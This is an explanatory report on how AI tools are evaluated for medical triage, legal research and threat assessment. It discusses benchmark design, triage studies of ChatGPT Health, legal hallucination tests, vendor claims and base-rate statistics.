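About a third of the test's cases come from physicians who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Both choices probably make the test harder for models than everyday questions, so they are unlikely to explain the models' lead over physicians. The physicians' score still needs careful reading, because OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own products. Rubrics can also favour thorough written answers, while a good doctor asked a quick question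 by a colleague may give only the part that matters.

The same product can score very differently on another measure. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that, according to OpenAI, physicians rated 99.6% of the responses they reviewed as safe and accurate. Both 99.6% and 59.0 can be correct. The first measures how often physicians found an answer acceptable, and the second measures how much of an ideal answer the tool supplied on difficult cases, so a buyer who saw only one would have a very incomplete picture of the tool.

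OpenAI has since tested the health answers of its free chatbot in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant highest and found that it missed warning signs less often than the other physicians did. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses in real use flagged for factual problems fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether such problems are now rare.

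In November 2026, *InclusionMed* reported more recent results from outside OpenAI. The collaboration ran 22 models eight times on each HealthBench Professional case and averaged the grades, which does not show how bad the worst answer was. Among the ten models that did best across all its tests, GPT-6 Astra led in each of the six medical specialties reported by name, with scores from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. In psychiatry, the ten models' scores ranged from 23.0 to 70.2, so a user's choice of model can matter a great deal.

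All ten did better at communicating with patients than at any other type of task. Their median score was 69.1 for communication, compared with 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. This is a problem for people who defer to a tool, because they can judge how clearly it explains something much more easily than whether its decision is right.

### The ChatGPT Health study

ChatGPT Health launched on 7 January 2026, and researchers in New York began testing it two days later. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), is the one announced by Mount Sinai that found the mistaken advice about asthma. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions,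 producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care.

Every prompt required a short explanation, a confidence figure and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. It also required the tool to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

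In the half of the vignettes with a single correct level, the tool was right 93% of the time at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A and 48% at level D (emergencies). The study became known for the emergency result. The tool under-triaged, or recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, in 33 of 64 emergency responses (about 52%). All 64 responses came from four vignettes.

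| Emergency | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

(Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin.)

A percentage based on 64 responses is less precise than that number suggests, because the 16 versions of a vignette describe the same illness and mostly got the same answer. A standard correction for such clustering divides the number of responses by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of responses per vignette and $\rho$ is how strongly they resemble one another. Here $k$ is 16 and the table implies a $\rho$ of about 0.6, so the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent ones. One of the journal's peer reviewers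 made the same point about the whole study, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its answers.

The reviewers also questioned how few emergencies there were. In response, the researchers tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, each again in two versions and 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including these lowers its under-triage rate for emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192 responses). Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in real life, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

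Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the tool recognises textbook emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The tool's explanations fit this conclusion. For example, it described the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The hypothesis is plausible, but two illnesses are not enough to establish it.

The same reviewer objected that real patients do not ask for a letter. The researchers replied that they had chosen letters so that others could reproduce the scoring, and acknowledged that they had tested only one wording of the prompt. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that the tool was unlikely to do better with real patients, who give less complete information.

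### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format affected accuracy. In their first study, five models answered questions about 17 new scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them.

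One asthma case produced a much larger difference. When the researchers asked the models to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Two Claude models did so in both formats. The letter format seemed to have caused the failures, and the title of an early version of the paper said so.

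The second study, which used the original 60 vignettes, did not support such a simple conclusion. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient's message without changing the facts, and had a physician check every rewrite. They then tested six models on the cases in four formats. The last column of the table covers only the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
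|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models did slightly worse when they replied freely to a patient's message. They did best when they got the natural message but had to choose a lettered answer. The researchers changed their title to say that format matters as well as capability.

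The answers behind the 50% figure are less alarming than the figure itself, because every answer counted as an error recommended care the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has no letter for same-day care, and the AI graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they put this advice under C, the letter for 24 to 48 hours.

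Whether that is an error depends on what the patient does next. A patient who follows all of the advice should reach emergency care within hours, but one who remembers only "be seen today" may wait for an evening appointment. About 60% of the free-text answers included conditions of this kind, and 37% asked the patient a question. A doctor on the telephone would give much the same conditions and ask similar questions, but would then hear the patient's reply.

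*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the effect of multiple choice varies among smaller models too. The format hurt the performance of one version of Google's open Gemma model and helped a larger one. Instructions can also change results. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% when Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. That was the highest score in either study, although it came from a single run.

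### How much of the original finding remains

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. They tested newer or larger models without the product built around them, and used only the plain version of each vignette, which mentioned no reassuring friends or barriers to care. In the original data, ChatGPT Health got 80.0% of the 60 plain cases right and under-triaged one of four emergencies. The newer models' 17% should therefore be compared with one in four, not 52%, though four answers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

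Format does not fully explain the results, however. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level of care for the plain version and for 13 of the 16 versions overall. It was probably worse on this case than the later models. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, also did better on the original emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a result in which OpenEvidence under-triaged in 25% of responses when given only symptoms and in none when given measurements.

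The asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. Most models chose a level below D in every format, and the physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the only defensible choice. The two versions of the asthma case account for 28 of the 33 original errors, so accepting C for both would lower the error rate from 52% to 8%. But three other physicians disagreed with the auditor and had guidelines to support them, and the version with measurements gives stronger grounds for D.

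The remaining finding is narrower than the headline. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health sometimes told people with either of two serious conditions that they could wait a day or two. The five errors on ketoacidosis are especially hard to excuse, since the patient's blood tests met the diagnostic criteria and the tool often named the condition.

According to Pulse, a British publication for doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The free-text results give the first point some support. The second point makes any published result, good or bad, harder to rely on, because the tool people use today may not be the one researchers tested.

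### What a sound test reports

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that testers run the same cases in several formats, report how often graders disagree and in which direction errors fall, and let the model ask questions before they score its advice. The psychiatric benchmark by Weilnhammer and colleagues does most of this but doesn't let the model ask questions. It tests 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes, made up of 28 types of case each written at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%).

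If those 415 responses were independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 4% and 8%. But many of them concerned the same type of case or came from the same chatbot. The researchers allowed for this and reported a range of 1.8% to 15.9%, which is a better guide to what the chatbots might do with new cases.

Changing the format made little difference here. In a second run, the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% in the first run. An AI grader assigned each sentence to a level, and two clinicians coded a sample of 240 to check it. They agreed with the grader 81.6% of the time and with each other 82.6% of the time, which suggests that a human grader would not have done much better.

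The choice of reference answer mattered somewhat more. When the researchers counted a case as an emergency only if at least 75% of clinicians had rated it as one, the share of emergencies that were under-triaged rose to 8.1%. Repeating the questions produced nearly the same answers.

Reporting the direction of errors changes the interpretation of the results most. The chatbots were right only 53% of the time, but 97% of their mistakes recommended care that was too urgent. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, getting only about 20% of these cases right. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency the most. Some exaggeration is sensible because a missed emergency is much worse than a needless appointment. But a user who is told "go now" for every problem learns nothing from the advice and may start to ignore it.

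ChatGPT Health sometimes recommended too little care and sometimes too much. For patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended too much care in 65% of responses, and in 95% when it was given no measurements.

The psychiatric test also has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes to fit each level of urgency, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages with a median length of 564 words. People in a crisis probably write less and leave more out. Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, employs two of the authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

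### Testing products and conversations

Many tests, including the psychiatric one, send questions directly to a model instead of through the product that people use, so they can miss important failures. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. In one scenario, a patient who had thought about a method of suicide saw the banner in all 16 runs. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, the banner never appeared. A test of the model alone could not have found this fault, because the banner is part of the product.

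GPT-5.4 gained 11 points inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which suggests that products can also improve on their models. But building a tool specially for medicine does not guarantee an improvement. According to a peer reviewer's summary of the main result of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), the specialist tools tested did no better than mass-market models on public benchmarks.

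The largest gap is in testing help for patients themselves. HealthBench Professional tests conversations with clinicians. The InclusionMed Collaboration considered 388 benchmarks, but none of those it kept was designed mainly to test help for patients and the public. The original HealthBench includes conversations with patients and the public, but the collaboration dropped it because it no longer distinguished well enough between models. Most tasks with an identifiable location were set in the United States.

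Only 79 of the 388 benchmarks involved more than one round of conversation. This is a serious omission because gathering information was the weakest of eight skills for seven of the ten leading models on HealthBench Professional. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a test can include each model's questions and give every model the same answers. Scripts would still not show what real people forget, misunderstand or ignore, which is why researchers at Oxford ran a trial with members of the public.

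## How is legal advice from AI tested?

Testers check whether a legal answer is right and whether the sources it cites support it. The triage tests did not check sources, because a patient needs only the right level of care. A lawyer also has to show a court the authority for a claim (the statute, judgment or other source of law behind it). In one demanding test from October 2026, the best model gave a correct answer with sources that supported it on 43% of questions.

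### What makes a legal answer wrong

The best-known error is an invented case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. But an answer can be wrong even if every case in it exists. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found examples in tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research:

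- The case does not support the claim. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule about loan collateral, although the court had held the opposite.
- The law is out of date. Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.
- The authority does not apply, perhaps because it comes from another state or another kind of court. When the researchers asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court.
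- The question contains a false premise and the answer accepts it. One question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, failed to correct this and added more false information.

An invented case is the easiest of these errors to catch. Anyone can use CourtListener, a free database, to check within seconds whether a cited case exists. A real case passes that check even if it decides a different point, as in the earlier example of the lawyer with a filing due. The user also has to read the judgment and work out whether it still binds the relevant court. People who defer to the AI do neither, and a working link may reassure them. For example, when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another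 judge had decided.

Even after a warning, a user may not read the cited case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

Citation checkers help users catch a larger share of errors, but only when the error is an invented case. If models stop inventing cases but keep misreading real ones, the remaining errors will be harder to find.

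### The first test of lawyers' own tools

Magesh and colleagues tested the research tools between March and May 2024. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. Vendors had promoted this method as a remedy for hallucination. The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, filing them publicly before the test so they could not pick questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

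Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were specific to a place or time, including some on which federal appeals courts disagreed. Of the rest, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers graded the answers by hand in two steps. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but a partial answer with no false statements counted as correct. They then marked each correct answer as grounded if its citations supported its main claims, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if it cited nothing for them. An answer was accurate if it was correct and grounded. It was a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A fourth person graded a sample of 48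 answers using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% and hallucinated about as often as it answered accurately. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three.

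Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement was enough to count against an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. That explains some of the gap, but many of Westlaw's errors were basic. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, often after it had found relevant documents. Lexis+ AI's most common problem was finding the wrong documents.

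False premises were less of a problem than the researchers had feared. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained them, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations. But there were only 22 such questions, and some were absurd (one concerned the theft of sunlight from solar panels), so the result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a tenant's or an employee's plausible misunderstandings. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* cites a later study in which most tools accepted false premises in leading questions.

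LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study by Magesh and colleagues outdated and criticises people who still use it against vendors in 2026. This is fair for the percentages, since the models and products have changed. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during testing. They also chose difficult questions and never presented 17% or 33% as hallucination rates in ordinary use. But their definition of a hallucination is still useful, because it covers the errors that a citation lookup misses.

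### AI tools against lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared four products with human lawyers in *VLAIR*, a study published in October 2025. The study used 200 questions from law firms but later dropped one because of a mistake in its wording. The products were ChatGPT and three legal tools called Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions with any research tools they liked except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

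Accuracy made up 50% of the score, and authoritativeness, meaning the quality of the citations, made up 40%. Appropriateness, meaning whether a lawyer could send the answer to a client unchanged, made up 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports accuracy scores of 79% to 81% for Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, 80% for Alexi, and 71% for the lawyers.

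Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors or omissions could still get two, so the accuracy score, like HealthBench's, is not the share of answers that were right. An average of 80% could mean that one answer in five got no points and the rest got all three, or that three in five lost a point for minor flaws and the rest lost none. A user who defers to the tool would much prefer the second case. The weights raise a similar problem, because a clearly written answer that cited the right sources but reached the wrong conclusion could in principle get half the marks.

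The lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products, but the lawyers' average score was lower. Vals AI thinks they lost marks by writing short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. For example, on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they said little about the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% or more.

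Results also varied by type of question. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types, particularly where a question required context or judgment. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sold through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and got full marks, but some AI products treated it as a real estate question. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools on five types, though its citations were weaker on all but one. On 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

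LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the largest vendors, did not opt in to the study, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. The study therefore provides little information about the products that many American lawyers use. It may also make legal AI as a whole look better than it is, since Vals AI let vendors withdraw and those with weak products had the most reason to do so, though this is not evidence that any particular absent product was weak. At least one participant is also a customer of Vals AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that Vals AI published the results three months after collecting the answers.

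### Tests from 2026

Independent researchers who have access to a vendor's product can test it without the vendor's cooperation. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* with tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis that survey the law of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a certain kind of programme. The reference answers came from a survey that takes government attorneys more than six months to compile.

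Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the official survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, so a lawyer who assumed that a state missing from its list had no such law would often be wrong.

The official survey also had gaps. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, was at first scored as 83% accurate. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be laws the government attorneys had missed, and its accuracy rose to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so their true scores may be somewhat higher. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background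 information they gave it.

Vals AI's newer benchmark, from October 2026, is a demanding test of open-ended legal research. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 413 questions written by practising attorneys, along with tools to search the web and a database of cases. An answer passed only if it met every criterion in its rubric and its citations were valid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with passing answers to 42.9% of questions, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.0%. The weakest model passed on 12.6%.

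Claude Opus 4.8 also earned 85.4% of the available marks. The two figures are compatible because the rubrics averaged more than nine criteria. A model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion more often than that, presumably because the criteria it missed were concentrated in the harder questions.

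Many of the failures were serious, though some would matter more to a lawyer writing a brief than to a tenant deciding whether to sue. Across all the models, answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which included the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. Pass rates averaged 44.2% in health law but only 14.9% in family law, where people without a lawyer may well turn to a chatbot. Whether a chatbot has looked anything up also matters a great deal to users. Without its tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on only 8.7% of questions.

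These models are a generation old, but newer ones show the same gap between partial and complete success. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on 19 November 2026, tests whether models can produce legal documents from a set of files, using tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual criteria but met every criterion in only 27.1% of the tasks. The tasks involve no legal research, so the result cannot be compared directly with the 42.9%.

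Models look much better when tested on short reasoning questions. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* on 1 October with 88.6%, but its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, completed only 5% of the Harvey tasks.

### What vendors claimed

Independent results have fallen well short of vendors' advertising.

| Claim | Independent result |
|---|---|
| LexisNexis: Lexis+ AI provides "linked hallucination-free legal citations" | Hallucinations in 17% of answers (Magesh and colleagues) |
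| Thomson Reuters executive: retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool | Hallucinations in 33% of answers (Magesh and colleagues) |
| Westlaw: its fifty-state surveys contain "current and thorough findings" | 58% accuracy (Afane and colleagues) |
| LexisNexis: its fifty-state surveys reduce weeks of research to minutes | 64% accuracy, with 71% of the listed provisions missed (Afane and colleagues) |

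LexisNexis's claim about citations was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. A lawyer could easily take the claim to mean that the cited cases supported the answers.

Some lawyers trusted such claims. LLRX describes an attorney who cited LexisNexis's assurance to defend a faulty filing. The court fined the attorney $3,500. LexisNexis has since replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy" in the title of the original post. Other vendors have also become more cautious, and several now tell users to "trust but verify". Harvey seems never to have promised perfect output, and it published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

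### Why court cases do not give an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

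To get an error rate from such a count, one would have to know how many filings people prepared with AI and how many of the errors courts caught. Let $N$ be the number of filings prepared with AI, $h$ the share of drafts that contain a hallucination, $s$ the share of those that get past the person filing them, and $d$ the share of the remaining ones that lead to a decision in the database. Then

$$\text{count} = N \times h \times s \times d$$

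Charlotin can observe only the count. Four hundred cases in a quarter could come from 40,000 filings, of which 1% ended up in the database, or from four million, of which 0.01% did. The value of $d$ also varies by country and by type of error. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, and an opponent can expose an invented case in seconds, while a misread one may go unnoticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally leaves out mere allegations and includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material.

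The number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, which would mean that $h$ has fallen, but the count would also fall if lawyers became more careful, which would lower $s$. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. Adding the 2026 figures to the 690 cases known in mid-December 2025 gives 2,080, about 250 fewer than the current total, so he probably found many older cases late.

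Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He may well be right about invented cases in court, but the database cannot show how often AI misdescribes real cases, or how often it gives bad advice that never reaches a court. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they have no claim and the tenant never files one, the database will not include the error.

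### Questions without a settled answer

Most of these tests use questions whose answers lawyers can agree on. Drozdov and colleagues, for example, excluded matters of strategy and judgment because the answers weren't objective enough. Even so, attorneys grading the same answers agreed on only 83.4% of the individual criteria. Tests limited to such questions measure how models handle relatively settled law, but people often consult a lawyer because the law is unsettled.

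The models did worse when sources conflicted, even though the questions still had objective answers. They gave passing answers to 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for rubric length and the number of sources.

In medicine, testers can accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in a borderline case, but legal questions often have no middle ground. A contract clause, for example, is either enforceable or not. Testers could wait for a court to decide and use its ruling as the reference answer, but a lawyer can give sound advice about an open question and still lose the case.

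A tester can, however, check whether an answer describes a legal disagreement correctly. If federal appeals courts are split, a good answer should report the split and identify the rule that applies where the user lives. A tool would be penalised for presenting a disputed point as settled or a settled point as disputed. In the 2024 test, Lexis+ AI described a question about medical leave as unresolved in one federal circuit, citing older lower-court rulings against a recent binding decision. Such an answer could lead a client to spend money arguing a point already settled against them, even though its caution sounds responsible.

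## How can a threat assessment be tested when threats are rare and outcomes are often unknown?

A threat assessment is a judgment about whether a person, object or place is dangerous, such as whether a student who wrote a threatening message will attack a school. Testers can try a tool on cases with known answers, such as footage of people carrying guns or umbrellas. But whether people should act on its alarms also depends on how common real threats are where the tool is used. Often nobody knows how common they are, because a plot that police interrupted and a boast that was never serious can leave the same record.

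### Why most alarms are false

American schools receive roughly 100,000 threats a year, according to Riedman in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* Suppose that 10 of them (an invented number) are real, meaning that an attack would follow if nobody stepped in. Suppose also that a tool flags 99% of real threats (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity).

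On average the tool flags 9.9 of the 10 real threats. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The school system gets about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 are real.

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value, or PPV. If $b$ is the base rate (how common real threats are among the cases), $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, then

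$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

In the example, the chance that an alarm is real is just under 1%. The developer could still truthfully advertise the tool as 99% accurate, and a head teacher might take that to mean that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. A tool that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

Better sensitivity would hardly change the PPV, the share of alarms that are real, because the tool already finds nearly every real threat. For half the alarms to be real, the tool could raise only about 10 false alarms in 99,990 harmless cases, a specificity of 99.99%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that its specificity was that high.

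The other way to raise the PPV is to use the tool on fewer, more worrying cases. If counsellors first narrowed the 100,000 threats to 1,000 that included all 10 real ones, the same tool would raise about 20 alarms, and half would be real. A PPV from a vendor's test is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in a school. If half the cases in the test set were real threats, this tool's PPV would be 99%.

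### When the alarms are worth having

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Net benefit puts detections and false alarms on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $TP$ the number of real threats flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless cases flagged, and $p$ the lowest risk at which one would act. As with expected loss, someone who would act on a 1-in-1,001 chance counts each false alarm as a thousandth of a detected threat. Ignoring every threat has a net benefit of zero, so a tool with a negative net benefit is worse than no tool.

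| A detected threat is worth | Risk at which one would act | Net benefit per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | +8.9 |
| 101 false alarms | 0.98% | 0 |
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% | −10.1 |

In the first row, the tool is as useful as one that found 8.9 threats and raised no false alarms. In the last row, it does harm, even though its accuracy is the same. Net benefit is positive only when $p$ is below the PPV.

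*Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (Abreu Filho, 2026) proposes this test for language models in forensic psychiatry, where clinicians advise courts on matters such as a defendant's risk of violence. Whether a model is used would depend on the local base rate and on how much weight each jurisdiction gives each kind of harm. Because people disagree about those weights, the method calculates net benefit over a range of values of $p$. The article's illustrative demonstrations explain how to do the calculation but don't show that any model would pass.

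The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. If a guard looks at the picture and dismisses it within a few seconds, detecting one gun could easily justify 1,000 false alarms. If every alarm sends armed police to a school, somebody will probably be hurt over the course of 1,000 false alarms. A detector that is worth having when a competent person reviews its alarms can therefore be dangerous without that review.

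### Outcomes that nobody observes

These calculations require knowing which threats were real, and intervention makes that difficult to find out. If police visit a student whom a tool has flagged and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the student may never have been dangerous. If an auditor counted every flagged person who did not attack as a false alarm, a tool whose warnings always led to successful prevention would score zero. A useless tool could get a perfect score if its vendor counted each of those people as a prevented attack.

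A Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report. OpenAI alerted the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told the chatbot that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none. OpenAI had good reason to report him, but even after his conviction, nobody can know whether he would have killed her.

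People rarely follow up on threats that a tool clears, so the threats it misses can go unrecorded. Suppose investigators look into about 1,005 alarms and find five real threats. Their records would look the same whether the tool had caught all the threats that existed or only five of ten. If five real threats were hidden among the roughly 99,000 cleared cases, a random check of 1,000 of those cases would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

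Testers can partly make up for the shortage of real cases by staging threats, such as carrying replica guns past a camera. They can also run a tool without showing its output to the people making decisions, so that its warnings do not affect what happens, although those people will still intervene in cases that worry them. Testers can also use old cases with known outcomes, but language models were probably trained on accounts of famous attacks and may recognise the attacker instead of assessing the risk. Ignoring a random half of the serious warnings would be the cleanest experiment, but it would be unethical.

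### Studies of language models and violence risk

Because outcomes are hard to get, researchers often compare language models with experts instead. In a doctoral dissertation, Riedman, who created a database of American school shootings, had six models rate the severity of six fictitious threats based on 1,000 real ones. Riedman then compared the ratings with those that 245 law enforcement officers had given the same threats in an earlier study. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' average, with no statistically significant difference, and varied less than the officers' did.

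Riedman treats closeness to the officers' average rating as accuracy, but the scenarios were fictitious, so there were no real outcomes to compare the ratings with. If the officers all overrated the same kind of threat, a model that agreed with them would be wrong too. The study also used only six scenarios, so the lack of a significant difference between the models and officers is weak evidence that they would agree on others.

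The lower variation is a real advantage, though a limited one. If $X$ is a rating and $\theta$ the true level of danger, the average squared error has two parts:

$$E\big[(X-\theta)^2\big] = \big(E[X]-\theta\big)^2 + \text{Var}(X)$$

The error in a rating has two parts, bias and inconsistency. Researchers can measure inconsistency by collecting several ratings of the same case, but they cannot measure bias without knowing the true threat level, $\theta$. A model that gave every threat the same rating would have no variance, even if many of those ratings were wrong. Riedman suggests that language models could be the sole assessor in rural or poorly funded schools that lack trained experts. The study does not support using them alone there, since these schools are the least able to notice a biased rating.

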